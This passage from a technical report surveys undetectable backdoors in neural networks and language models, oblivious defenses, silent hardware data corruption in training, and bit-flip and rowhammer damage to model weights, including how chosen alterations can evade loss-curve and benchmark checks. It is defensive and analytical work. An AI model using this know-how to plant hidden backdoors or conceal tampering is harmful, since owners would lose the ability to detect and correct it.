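The same paper has a stronger theorem for testers with white-box access, but it covers only a few simple kinds of network. The main one uses random Fourier features. It has a single hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. A second version of the theorem covers a similar network with a different activation function. Both proofs need more specific assumptions than the existence of one-way functions. The first assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, an assumption also used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

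In these networks the malicious trainer uses the prescribed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Repeating the training with the same random numbers would produce the same model, so it would not expose the backdoor. The client would have to supply the random numbers or obtain proof that they were generated honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest having several servers generate them jointly, so that one honest server is enough.

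They describe the white-box result as a proof of concept, and it is weaker than the black-box one in two ways. Anyone who sees an ordinary input and its triggered version can work out the key and use it on other inputs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice-based version someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides, so the key gives its holder no special power.

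Their own theorem covers deeper networks. It guarantees that the altered and honest models are close in total variation, so even a tester with the full weights and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which is which. The key also differs in what it lets its holder do, which is to find pairs of clearly different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output.

The guarantee requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. The bound on the total variation is √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A value of 0.01 would require the first layer to compress its input 10,000-fold. The team's demonstration, a small model for pictures of clothing, compresses 784 numbers into 256, so √(m/n)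 is 0.57. At that size the theorem guarantees very little, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for later work.

Another white-box proof applies to image classifiers that people download in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that efficient testers cannot distinguish its altered classifiers from copies of the originals with random noise added to the weights. The alteration lowered ordinary accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 points. The proof does not cover comparisons with the original itself, and an owner who has the original could detect a drop of 1.5 points with about 2,700 test images if the flip rate is 10%.

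### Extensions to language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, obtain white-box undetectability for a much wider range of networks by assuming that developers obfuscate every model, including honest ones, before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. Obfuscation makes a program's code unintelligible without changing what the program does. Their result requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs of equal size that behave identically. If every released model is obfuscated this way, a tester who opens one sees scrambled code whether or not it has a backdoor.

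Extending the result to language models is harder because text is discrete. A loan amount can change by a cent, but no change to a word is that small. The extension therefore also assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message inside text that still reads normally.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Bogdanov and colleagues judge them "far from practical" because the obfuscation is inefficient. They also point out that even the honest models in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits. The weights in an ordinary language-model checkpoint come straight from training, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Replacing the expected network with an obfuscated one would itself be a conspicuous change.

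In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic backdoor directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists that work as one of the exceptions to its argument, which otherwise narrows the threat. Kaneko considers attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned training examples, meaning the responses that the model learns to give. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize triggered inputs, then a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. Such an attacker therefore can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

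Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights agreed with this. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recognizing the trigger required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's result is relevant to the threat that most worries Banerjee and Aarne, but it is less useful to someone who has to test a model. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs and usually has none before an attack. Kaneko's proof is also about working out the rule behind a backdoor, which is a different task from detecting one. And it doesn't apply when an intruder edits a checkpoint's weights directly.

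### From the theorems to a stored checkpoint

The attacker in these theorems is a trainer who can design the model freely before delivering it, not an intruder who gets brief access to a company's storage. The black-box theorem comes closest to the intruder's case because it starts from any existing classifier and needs no training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think it could become "a practically-viable generic attack". But the altered network in their proof contains components that the original lacks, whereas a checkpoint normally holds weights for an architecture that the owner's own software defines. They have not shown whether an intruder could get the same guarantee by changing only the numbers in an existing file.

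The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the security parameter grows. It doesn't give the probability of detection for a particular model and key length. For that, someone would have to choose a signature scheme and estimate how long the best known attack on it takes.

Under the black-box theorem, a tester who can query a trusted copy of the original model alongside the altered one still can't find an input where they differ, and more queries or a better statistical test won't help. But an owner who has a digest from before the intrusion can detect the change by checking the current file against it, without finding the trigger.

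Goldwasser and colleagues show that most natural versions of the signature-based backdoor survive further training, so an owner without a clean copy cannot rely on it to erase the backdoor. They also prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change at all. An owner could easily spot this extreme case by trying to fine-tune the model, because it would not change.

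These theorems all concern specially designed alterations, and a real intruder may use a cruder method. Researchers who have edited actual language models have mostly used methods with no proof of undetectability, so experiments must determine how well tests detect those edits.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that neutralize a possible backdoor without checking whether there is one. It compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. The approach goes back to 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors.

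Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. A user wants to know 38 + 45, which may be one of those questions. The user picks a random number, say 71, and asks for 38 + 71, which gives 9, and 45 − 71, which gives 74, then asks for 9 + 74 and gets 83, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so the user repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result, without ever learning which questions the program gets wrong.

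The method replaces a suspicious input to the model with several random ones, and the defender combines the model's answers to these into an answer for the original input. An attacker can corrupt the answer to a chosen input, but corrupting the answers to many random inputs would lower the model's measured accuracy. The method works without access to the weights, even against undetectable backdoors.

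To remove the backdoor, the defender has to know two things. The first is that the model is accurate on average. An ordinary accuracy test can't find the backdoor, but it can establish average accuracy with on the order of 1/ε² random examples, where ε is the error rate the defender can accept. The second is that the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern and the inputs have a known distribution. The attacker can't influence the pattern or the distribution, but the defender has to be right about both.

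The proofs cover simple patterns. If the correct answer is nearly a linear function of the inputs, the number of questions needed to clean an answer doesn't depend on the number of inputs. However, the basic version multiplies the permitted error by 20 times the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the model has to be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most questions for the cleaned answer to be accurate to within one unit. For quadratic functions of 100 inputs, the factor is about four billion. A different method produces a whole clean model instead of single answers, and covers functions such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct continuation of a text follows any pattern of this kind, and the team lists finding broader families of real-world data as an open problem.

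The 2022 paper had already proposed a simpler defense, which averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. It assumes that the correct answer varies smoothly with the input, and it works only if the random changes are larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows how large the random changes are can design a backdoor that takes a larger change to activate.

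A defender can also leave the model alone and screen each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyze this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces an altered function that differs from the original on the trigger and on at most a small fraction of other inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must determine which pair it received. The trigger has to be random because defense would be impossible if the attacker could choose it.

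In this game, an efficient defense exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so no efficient defense can protect every possible network. A defense might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

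Detecting hostile inputs and neutralizing them are not always equally hard. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove that for classification tasks, a defender who can do one can also do the other. For generative tasks, such as those language models perform, they construct an example where hostile inputs can be neutralized but not detected.

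## What the loss curve shows when training hardware miscalculates

Faulty chips sometimes alter a model during training without anyone intending it or noticing. This silent data corruption gives researchers a natural experiment, because they can train the same model on a healthy machine and see exactly what changed. The errors also aren't designed to get past the tests.

Memory chips store check bits that reveal most storage errors, but they don't catch arithmetic errors. If a processor multiplies two numbers incorrectly, memory stores the wrong answer with check bits that match it. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, list manufacturing defects, aging parts and radiation among the causes of such faults, and add that heat and heavy use make them more likely.

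### How often it happens

Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that such corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite both figures in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. Meta's figure counts only corruption that stopped the run, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

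The most recent count comes from ByteDance, which built a system to look for these errors continuously. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. For a job with 10,000 GPUs, that is about one incident every eight days, close to Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. Incidents became rarer as the company removed faulty GPUs, falling from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

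Testing the chips before use doesn't solve the problem. In *SDCs in the Wild*, another ByteDance team (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only a quarter of the faults had appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Some defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time the team repeated the work that had exposed them, but others did so about once in 100 million repetitions.

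### Fifteen faulty machines and fifteen healthy ones

Ma's team obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's routine tests and paired each with a healthy one. They compiled the training program so that every healthy machine did its operations in the same order and got the same results down to the last bit. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

They first measured the errors in the gradient, which is a list with one number per weight that the optimizer uses to calculate each adjustment. After every step they copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one, so that errors could not build up. Their measure of noise was the largest value, over all steps, of

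‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

Here g is the correct gradient, g′ is the faulty machine's gradient, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The worst machine reached 5.1%, and eight of the 15 machines stayed below 1%.

The team then let the errors accumulate while each pair trained a model of the same design as Llama 3 8B from scratch on Wikipedia text for 2,500 steps. The loss curves of all 15 faulty machines were practically identical to the healthy curve, but their weights drifted steadily away from the healthy weights. On one faulty machine, the weights matched the healthy ones exactly for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly.

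The weights drifted at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, although some machines made errors millions of times as often as others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly triggers the drift. Once two copies of a model differ at all, training magnifies the difference, and the copies end up with different weights that predict text about equally well. Ordinary rounding differences would presumably start the same drift. If so, the distance between two sets of weights reveals a hardware fault only when the arithmetic is fully reproducible.

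*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an *IEEE Micro* article that also used real faulty hardware, supports part of this explanation. It found that the effect of corruption depends strongly on how stable the training is.

Fine-tuning gave more varied results. Ma's team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions and compared each faulty machine's model with the healthy machine's. They also fine-tuned a model on healthy hardware with a different random seed, which changed the order of the training examples. These are some of the results for CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test:

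| Machine | Largest gradient noise in pretraining | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Answers that differ from the healthy model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 90.79% | 0 |
| Healthy, different seed | 0 | 89.50% | 6.70% |
| Faulty, no. 11 | 5.1% | 90.61% | 4.54% |
| Faulty, no. 10 | 1.0% | 89.97% | 4.93% |
| Faulty, no. 6 | 0.4% | 0.00% | 100% |

On machine 6, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on CosmosQA, a reading test, and the finished model got every question wrong. Machine 6's model also scored zero on RACE, another reading test, but did about as well as the healthy machine's on the other four tasks. A few other machines had loss spikes earlier in fine-tuning on CosmosQA, but their models recovered. The size of the gradient noise did not predict the harm, since machine 11 was the noisiest of the 15 and never ruined a model.

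Any benchmark would reveal a model that scores zero. Changes in the other models were harder to interpret, because a new random seed usually changed at least as many answers as the faulty hardware did. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was an exception. The new seed changed 14.57% of answers, and six faulty machines changed more, including machine 9 at 21.49%. Yet all six models scored higher than the healthy machine's model, so a model with drifted weights and changed answers is not necessarily worse.

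The pretraining result is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues compared losses and weights but did not run benchmarks on the pretrained models, so they could have missed damage to a single ability. The runs were also short. The team saw no loss spikes, but they acknowledge that spikes occur in longer runs of larger models.

### Lasting faults that barely move the loss

Researchers can't choose where a real hardware defect occurs, so to compare locations they have to simulate defects in software. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *TrainSDC* with two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in the output of one component in one layer. The SmolLM2 runs lasted about 800 steps, about eight of which were faulty.

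The team measured how far the loss rose above that of a clean run, recording the largest gap at any step and the gap at the last step. They also repeated the clean runs to see how much the loss varied between them. For SmolLM2, the clean runs differed by at most 0.00046 in final loss, but by up to 0.0093 earlier in training. For NanoChat, the figures were 0.00039 and 0.0032.

The faults that moved the loss most at once tended to fade, while some that barely moved it left the largest deviations at the end. The lasting damage came from the query and key computations in attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For each token, the model compares a list of numbers called the query with another list, called the key, for every token it can draw on. Each of those tokens also has a value, which holds the information to pass on. The output is

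output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where v₁ to vₙ are the values and a₁ to aₙ are shares that the model calculates from the query and the keys. The shares always add up to 1.

If an attention value is a million times too large, the output becomes huge and the loss jumps, but later clean training steps largely repair the damage. If a query or key is wrong, the attention shares still add up to 1, so the output is an average of normal values and has a normal size. But the model has drawn on the wrong tokens, and it adjusts its weights accordingly. A person watching the loss curve would therefore investigate the faults whose damage is mostly repaired and overlook the ones that last. Xia and colleagues saw the same pattern in SmolLM2 when they made the faults ten times rarer, moved them to another layer, or changed the number of corrupted values.

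They also tested how much an alarm on loss spikes helps. They trained models with the Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B designs from random weights and injected errors at almost every step. With ten corrupted numbers each time, the Llama model's held-out perplexity ended 4.04 higher than in a clean run (about 1.7%) without the alarm, and 4.03 higher with it. With 100,000 corrupted numbers each time, the run without the alarm broke down completely. The alarm prevented the breakdown, but perplexity still ended 27.6 higher, or about 12%.

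The experiment used small, barely trained models and far more errors than real hardware produces, so it is better evidence about which faults show up in the loss than about how much harm to expect in a large run.

### Signatures of a fault, and a detector built on them

Altenbernd and colleagues looked for better warning signs than the loss. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU and flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications, which take up much of the computing time. The numbers were in BF16 format, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the remaining digits. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves a number. The factor squares with each higher exponent bit, reaching about 10³⁸ for the highest. Only flips in the exponent raised the final loss measurably.

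How often the faults occurred made a large difference. Ten healthy runs of the smallest model, each from a different seed, ended at a held-out loss of 4.30 with a spread of 0.006. These are the results with one damaging type of fault:

| Steps with a fault | Held-out loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

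At one fault in 1,000 steps, the final loss showed no visible effect. In a broader set of trials with different fault locations and bits, the weights always differed from those of the matching clean run, even when the loss was normal.

Faults in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, sometimes produced a small loss spike that vanished at the next step. Others pushed the scores attention calculates from queries and keys to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. The team considers such a jump strong evidence of corruption because these scores normally change smoothly. Faults in the backward pass, when the program calculates the gradient, did more damage. The gradient's length, usually about 2, jumped to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and the loss often rose for a while afterward.

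Training programs usually limit such jumps by clipping, which shrinks any gradient that is too long. But when an error makes the length infinite, clipping shrinks the whole gradient to zero. The optimizer then continues in its old direction, and that batch of text contributes nothing to training. In a large run, one bad chip could waste a training step's work on thousands of GPUs.

The team's detector watches the size of the updates to the weights. For each group of weights, it calculates the root mean square of the update, and it takes the largest result, R. It raises an alarm at step t if

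|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ / (α√ΔG)

Here μ is the average jump in R early in training, α sets the sensitivity, and ΔG is the increase in gradient length since the previous step. After an alarm, the program repeats the step. In runs of 10,000 steps, injected faults raised the smallest model's loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and the detector brought it back to 3.50. The detector did equally well on the two larger models, slowed training by about 1%, and raised no false alarms in clean runs at the chosen sensitivity.

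Xia and colleagues tried the same approach on the faults in their own experiments, with less success. For the Llama model with ten corrupted numbers per event, the approach cut the rise in perplexity from 4.04 to 2.49. Altenbernd's team designed the detector to ignore small disturbances, which they regard as harmless noise, but Xia's results suggest that some of these disturbances add up.

The teams also disagree about the forward pass, where Altenbernd's team saw almost no lasting effect on the loss. This may be partly because Altenbernd's team compared the loss with the variation between seeds, which was over ten times as large as the difference between Xia's repeated clean runs. A lasting rise of 0.003 that would be obvious in Xia's experiment would be too small to notice in Altenbernd's.

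### Why a spike does not identify its cause

Loss spikes also occur when the hardware works correctly. Altenbernd and colleagues list model design, poor data and badly chosen training settings among the causes, and say they could not distinguish the small spikes from their injected faults from normal training behavior. Sudden jumps in gradient norm are ambiguous for the same reason.

The curve can also bend because the training text has changed. Hugging Face observed that Wikipedia gives a lower loss than web pages, so if a team adds more encyclopedia articles partway through a run, the training loss will fall even if the model has not improved. Adding text that is harder to predict, such as specialized material, can raise it. A team that keeps good records will know when it changed the mix. Measuring the loss on a fixed held-out text also helps, although that loss can shift as the model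 adapts to the new material.

Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which ByteDance's engineers restarted a run repeatedly from one checkpoint after a loss spike. The second run spiked too, but the third and fourth were normal, which led the engineers to suspect silent data corruption. Four of the next five spiked again, at different steps from before. A programming error would usually recur at the same step, so this strengthened their suspicion, and they took the affected machines offline. In other cases, the company's engineers had spent days or weeks looking for bugs in correct code.

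Moving a suspect run to a smaller cluster can make the comparison worse. When Zheng's team ran one training configuration on 64 and then 128 healthy GPUs, the loss changed more than when they added a faulty GPU to the 64-GPU set-up. The number of GPUs affects how the program divides the work and therefore how it rounds.

Missed faults are a bigger problem than false alarms. Monitoring the loss and the gradient length would have caught only 25% of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs. When the team injected faults, monitoring the loss caught 16% of them, on average 127 steps after the error. Any checkpoint saved between the error and its detection already contains the damage, so the latest checkpoint before a spike isn't necessarily safe to restore.

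### Repeating the calculation

Recomputation means repeating a calculation with the same inputs and comparing the results exactly. If the arithmetic is reproducible, this finds errors that the loss curve misses, because even a single wrong bit makes the results differ. An error is visible in the loss curve only if it moves the loss by more than its normal variation. Lei and colleagues describe a case where a single bit changed in a number held in GPU memory. The memory's own error checks missed the change, but the calculation that used the number gave a different result the second time, which revealed the fault.

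The program has to be fully deterministic for this to work. Engineers must fix the random seeds, the order of additions in every sum, and the order in which machines exchange results. Training can still include random choices if the program can repeat them exactly. Thinking Machines Lab noticeably slowed a model down by making its answers reproducible, but Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in training step time.

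When something looks wrong in a run, ByteDance's replay system reloads a recent checkpoint and splits the cluster into two halves that process the same text. It computes short fingerprints of the numbers that machines pass to one another and looks for a group of machines whose fingerprints differ. Fewer than 100 steps are usually enough. The company removes that group and resumes training within an hour, then repeats the faulty step layer by layer to find the defective GPU. Zheng's team compared this with other methods on injected faults:

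| Method | Faults found | Average delay in steps | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 16% | 127 | 0% |
| Gradient length | 17% | 109 | 0% |
| Limits on the optimizer's records | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| Replay with fingerprints | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
| Saving and comparing every number | 100% | 0 | more than 1,000% |

Replay also found all of the company's confirmed defective GPUs. That result is less impressive than the 91%, because the company used replay to confirm the defects.

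A system that waits for a suspicious sign can explain a loss spike, but it won't run if the loss never changes. AEGIS, a system from Lei's team, therefore checks for errors throughout training. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later in the same step. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions, so most of the repeated work it relies on is already part of training.

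For matrix multiplications, AEGIS uses a checksum. If C = AB, the sum of each row of C must equal the matching entry of A multiplied by the row sums of B. For example:

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- C then has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums 41 and 93.
- The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

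If a chip returned 52 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 95 and the check would fail. The check takes far less computation than a second multiplication, but rounding complicates it. When Ma's team tried such a checksum, it regularly flagged errors on only one of their faulty machines. They concluded that extra recomputation might be the best solution. Lei's team made the checksum more sensitive by adding up the numbers before the chip rounds them to 16 bits. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats the calculation while the GPU is idle and reports a fault only if the two results differ.

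AEGIS slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%, partly because it applied the checksums to only a sample of the multiplications. It caught all eight GPUs in a test set with known faults, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught two. Other checks later found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, whose errors were in a part of the model it didn't cover. Xia's team instead repeats the query and key calculations in every layer and uses less compute-intensive checks elsewhere. This added 1.65% to the training time of their Llama model and 6.76% to that of the smaller Qwen model. With ten corrupted numbers per event, both models ended with practically the same perplexity as in clean runs.

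Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare machine that repeats one machine's work at each step, switching to a different machine each time. Google used a similar arrangement for Gemini. With 1,000 machines, one spare adds just 0.1% to the hardware, but it checks each machine only once in 1,000 steps. Within 1,000 steps, the spare would usually catch a machine that errs at every step, but it would need about a million steps on average to catch one that errs in one step out of 1,000.

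Repeating a calculation on the same chip can miss an error. If the chip makes the same mistake twice, the results agree. This didn't happen in the incidents that Lei's team studied, because the errors were erratic. When they trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, only one run showed a different loss. But erratic errors also make the simplest remedy unreliable, which Lockwood describes in *Silent data corruption* as going back to a checkpoint and rerunning to see whether the problem recurs. A clean second run shows that the first one went wrong, but the machine may still be faulty. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which simulated thousands of lasting GPU defects during training, also reports blind spots in detecting them.

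### What accidents cannot show about an adversary

Hardware errors are accidental, so many of them affect numbers that hardly matter, and later training makes up for others. The mild results on most of Ma's machines are therefore weak evidence of what a deliberate change of the same size would do. Even among accidental faults, machine 6 ruined two models although its gradient noise was less than a tenth of machine 11's.

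Replay works because a defect in one chip is independent of the other chips. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot identify the fault by comparison if every copy contains the same corruption, which they consider very unlikely for defective GPUs. But this is normal when somebody has altered the checkpoint, the training data or the program, because every machine loads the same altered version and the copies would all agree. The seed error in SmolLM3 was an unintentional example, since a deterministic rerun would have repeated it exactly.

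Recomputation shows that the machines ran the program correctly on the inputs they received, but not that those inputs were the right ones. For a checkpoint file, the digest can help to check this.

The faults that the loss curve missed are better evidence of how well it would detect deliberate tampering than the faults it detected. It missed 84% of the faults that Zheng's team injected, even though nobody had chosen those faults to keep the loss steady. An adversary who knows that the owner watches the loss has a reason to choose changes that don't affect it, so the 16% detection rate isn't a sound basis for estimating how often the loss curve would reveal tampering.

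## Damage to finished weights, random and chosen

Further training can repair some of the damage that a faulty chip does to a model, but a finished model stays damaged until somebody notices. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary tests to reveal broad damage easily. Experiments on finished models mostly support this when the damage is random, but when somebody has chosen the damage, detection depends heavily on which test the owner runs.

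### How much random damage a model tolerates

The simplest experiment adds a small random number to every weight. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) did this to five image classifiers, using eight noise levels with standard deviations from 0.0005 to 0.1. The table gives the lowest level at which each model lost at least ten percentage points of accuracy on 5,000 test images:

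| Model | Noise level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 81.20% | 31.68% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.002 | 76.96% | 0.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 81.48% | 41.20% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | 82.74% | 40.70% |
| EffNet-B0 | 0.02 | 77.80% | 19.68% |

For every model, the next lower noise level was half as strong and caused a loss of less than ten points. Doubling that noise raised the loss to between 40 and 77 points.

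Language models also fail within a narrow range of noise levels. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested how well models write programs after noise was added to their weights at five levels from 0.0001 to 0.01. Many scores fell steeply from 0.003 upward, and at 0.01 Llama-3.1-8B scored almost zero. Copies stored at lower precision usually held up better than the originals.

*SANAI* (2026) instead flipped a random 1% to 8% of the stored bits. Every unprotected language model collapsed even at 1%. Perplexity rose to between 100 and 100,000 in the larger models and reached the experiment's ceiling of one million in those with fewer than three billion weights. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

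Any test would catch a collapse like that, and so would a few questions typed in by hand. At the other extreme, some damage is too small to matter. *LM-Fix* (2025) presents a detector for flipped bits and examines the few flips the detector missed. Most were in the least significant bits of the weights, and perplexity stayed normal, so there was no change in behavior for a test to detect.

Between these extremes, a model loses a few points, and the owner needs a large paired test to detect the loss reliably. In *SilentStriker*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), one altered copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the original scored 65.7%. By the power formula, a question-by-question comparison on 1,300 problems has about a 90% chance of detecting such a drop if 10% of answers change between right and wrong. Comparing only the two totals would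 detect it about 40% of the time.

This middle zone looks narrow for added noise, so random damage would land there mostly by luck. A saboteur with a private copy of the model can instead search for it by testing alterations. Banerjee and Aarne's expectation is therefore well founded for careless sabotage but weaker for a saboteur who measures the damage first.

### Why one bit can outweigh millions

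The effect of a flip depends on what the bit stands for. The 16-bit format called FP16 uses one bit for the sign of a number, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values, the number is

value = ±2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

where E is the whole number stored in the exponent bits and F the one stored in the fraction bits. A weight of 0.0625 has E = 11 and F = 0. Flipping different bits changes it as follows:

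| Bits flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.06256 |
| All ten fraction bits | 0.1249 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.03125 |
| Highest exponent bit | 4,096 |

All ten fraction bits together cannot quite double the weight. The highest exponent bit is normally 0, because almost all weights in a language model are smaller than 2. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to E, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Producing the same total change through the lowest fraction bit would require flipping it in about 67 million weights of this size, and in practice many of those changes would cancel out.

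The same flip changes a weight far more in BF16, which has three more exponent bits than FP16. The 8-bit integer format INT8 has no exponent. It stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, with a shared scale, so a flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) found that models recover best from flips in integer formats, followed by FP16, 32-bit floating point and BF16.

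Huang's team flipped one random bit at a time in three language models and tested them on 13 tasks, with ten trials per question. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, one flip in a stored weight lowered the average score across the tasks from 65.5% to 64.0%, and two flips in the same weight lowered it to 61.9%. The largest average drop across the three models was on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 42.4% to 37.4%.

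These averages look mild because they combine many harmless flips with a few severe ones. The team also compared bit positions, using errors in Phi's calculations instead of its stored weights. On yes-or-no questions where the clean model scored 84.00%, flipping the highest exponent bit lowered the score to 62.79%. Flipping any other bit gave between 80.46% and 92.89%, so the figures are noisy, but no other bit did nearly as much harm. One random flip in 16 hits the highest exponent bit. That alone would lower the average by (84.00 − 62.79)/16, or 1.33 points, close to the 1.29-point drop the team measured for random positions. Hardly any single flip lowers the score by about 1.3 points, so an owner with one damaged checkpoint probably has either a model that works normally or one with an obvious fault.

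### Memory faults on graphics processors

*GPUHammer* shows the same contrast with real single-bit errors, induced in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU running five image classifiers in FP16. Average accuracy fell from 71.26% to 0.08% when the error hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, but only to 71.24% when it hit a fraction bit.

The 0.08% is an average of each model's worst result in 50 attempts, each of which affected a different weight. But the worst of the first eight attempts had already destroyed more than 99% of the accuracy on average. The experiments ran with the GPU's error correction switched off. Switching it on corrects single flips, but takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine learning tasks by 3% to 10%. The team found no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

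Neither the file's digest nor a benchmark run before release can reveal a memory error that appears after loading. Only a test on the copy serving users can detect the damage, and the owner has to repeat the test because an error can appear at any time.

Later attacks can do more than corrupt a model. The Hacker News (2026) describes GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, and reports that GPUBreach can give an attacker full control of the computer. Schneier, in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes a researcher who says the same of GDDRHammer. Neither account gives accuracy figures for damaged models. An intruder with this much control could also alter the test program or its results, so the owner would do better to send the questions from another machine and score the answers there.

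### One chosen weight against millions of random flips

In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight could ruin a model with billions of weights. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on benchmarks fell to the level of guessing. Removing some 7,000 other unusually large weights, a few of them larger than the critical one, lowered accuracy by no more than a few percentage points. The size of a weight is therefore a poor predictor of how much the model depends on it.

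Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, provide the clearest comparison of random and chosen damage. They stored models in INT8 and flipped each bit of the main weight matrices with a probability of 0.03%, repeating this 1,000 times per model. They counted a perplexity above 100 as a catastrophic failure. They also recorded what a single critical bit could do:

| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
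|---|---|---|
| Clean perplexity | 5.18 | 6.13 |
| Random flips per trial, on average | 15.5 million | 15.7 million |
| Trials with perplexity above 100 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Worst perplexity in 1,000 trials | 934 | 32,500 |
| Perplexity after one chosen flip | 21,800 | 428,000 |

Flipping one chosen bit harmed Llama-2-7B more than flipping 15.5 million random bits did in any of the 1,000 trials. Liu and Chen examined representative random trials that had ended in collapse on OPT-125M, a much smaller model. They found that the random flips in those trials had happened to hit a critical bit, which could reproduce the collapse when flipped alone.

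The failure rates allow a rough estimate of how many critical bits each model has. If each bit has a 0.03% chance of flipping and one critical flip is enough to cause failure, a failure rate of 3.4% implies about 115 critical bits in Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-2-7B, the same calculation gives about three critical bits in 52 billion, but that estimate rests on a single failed trial.

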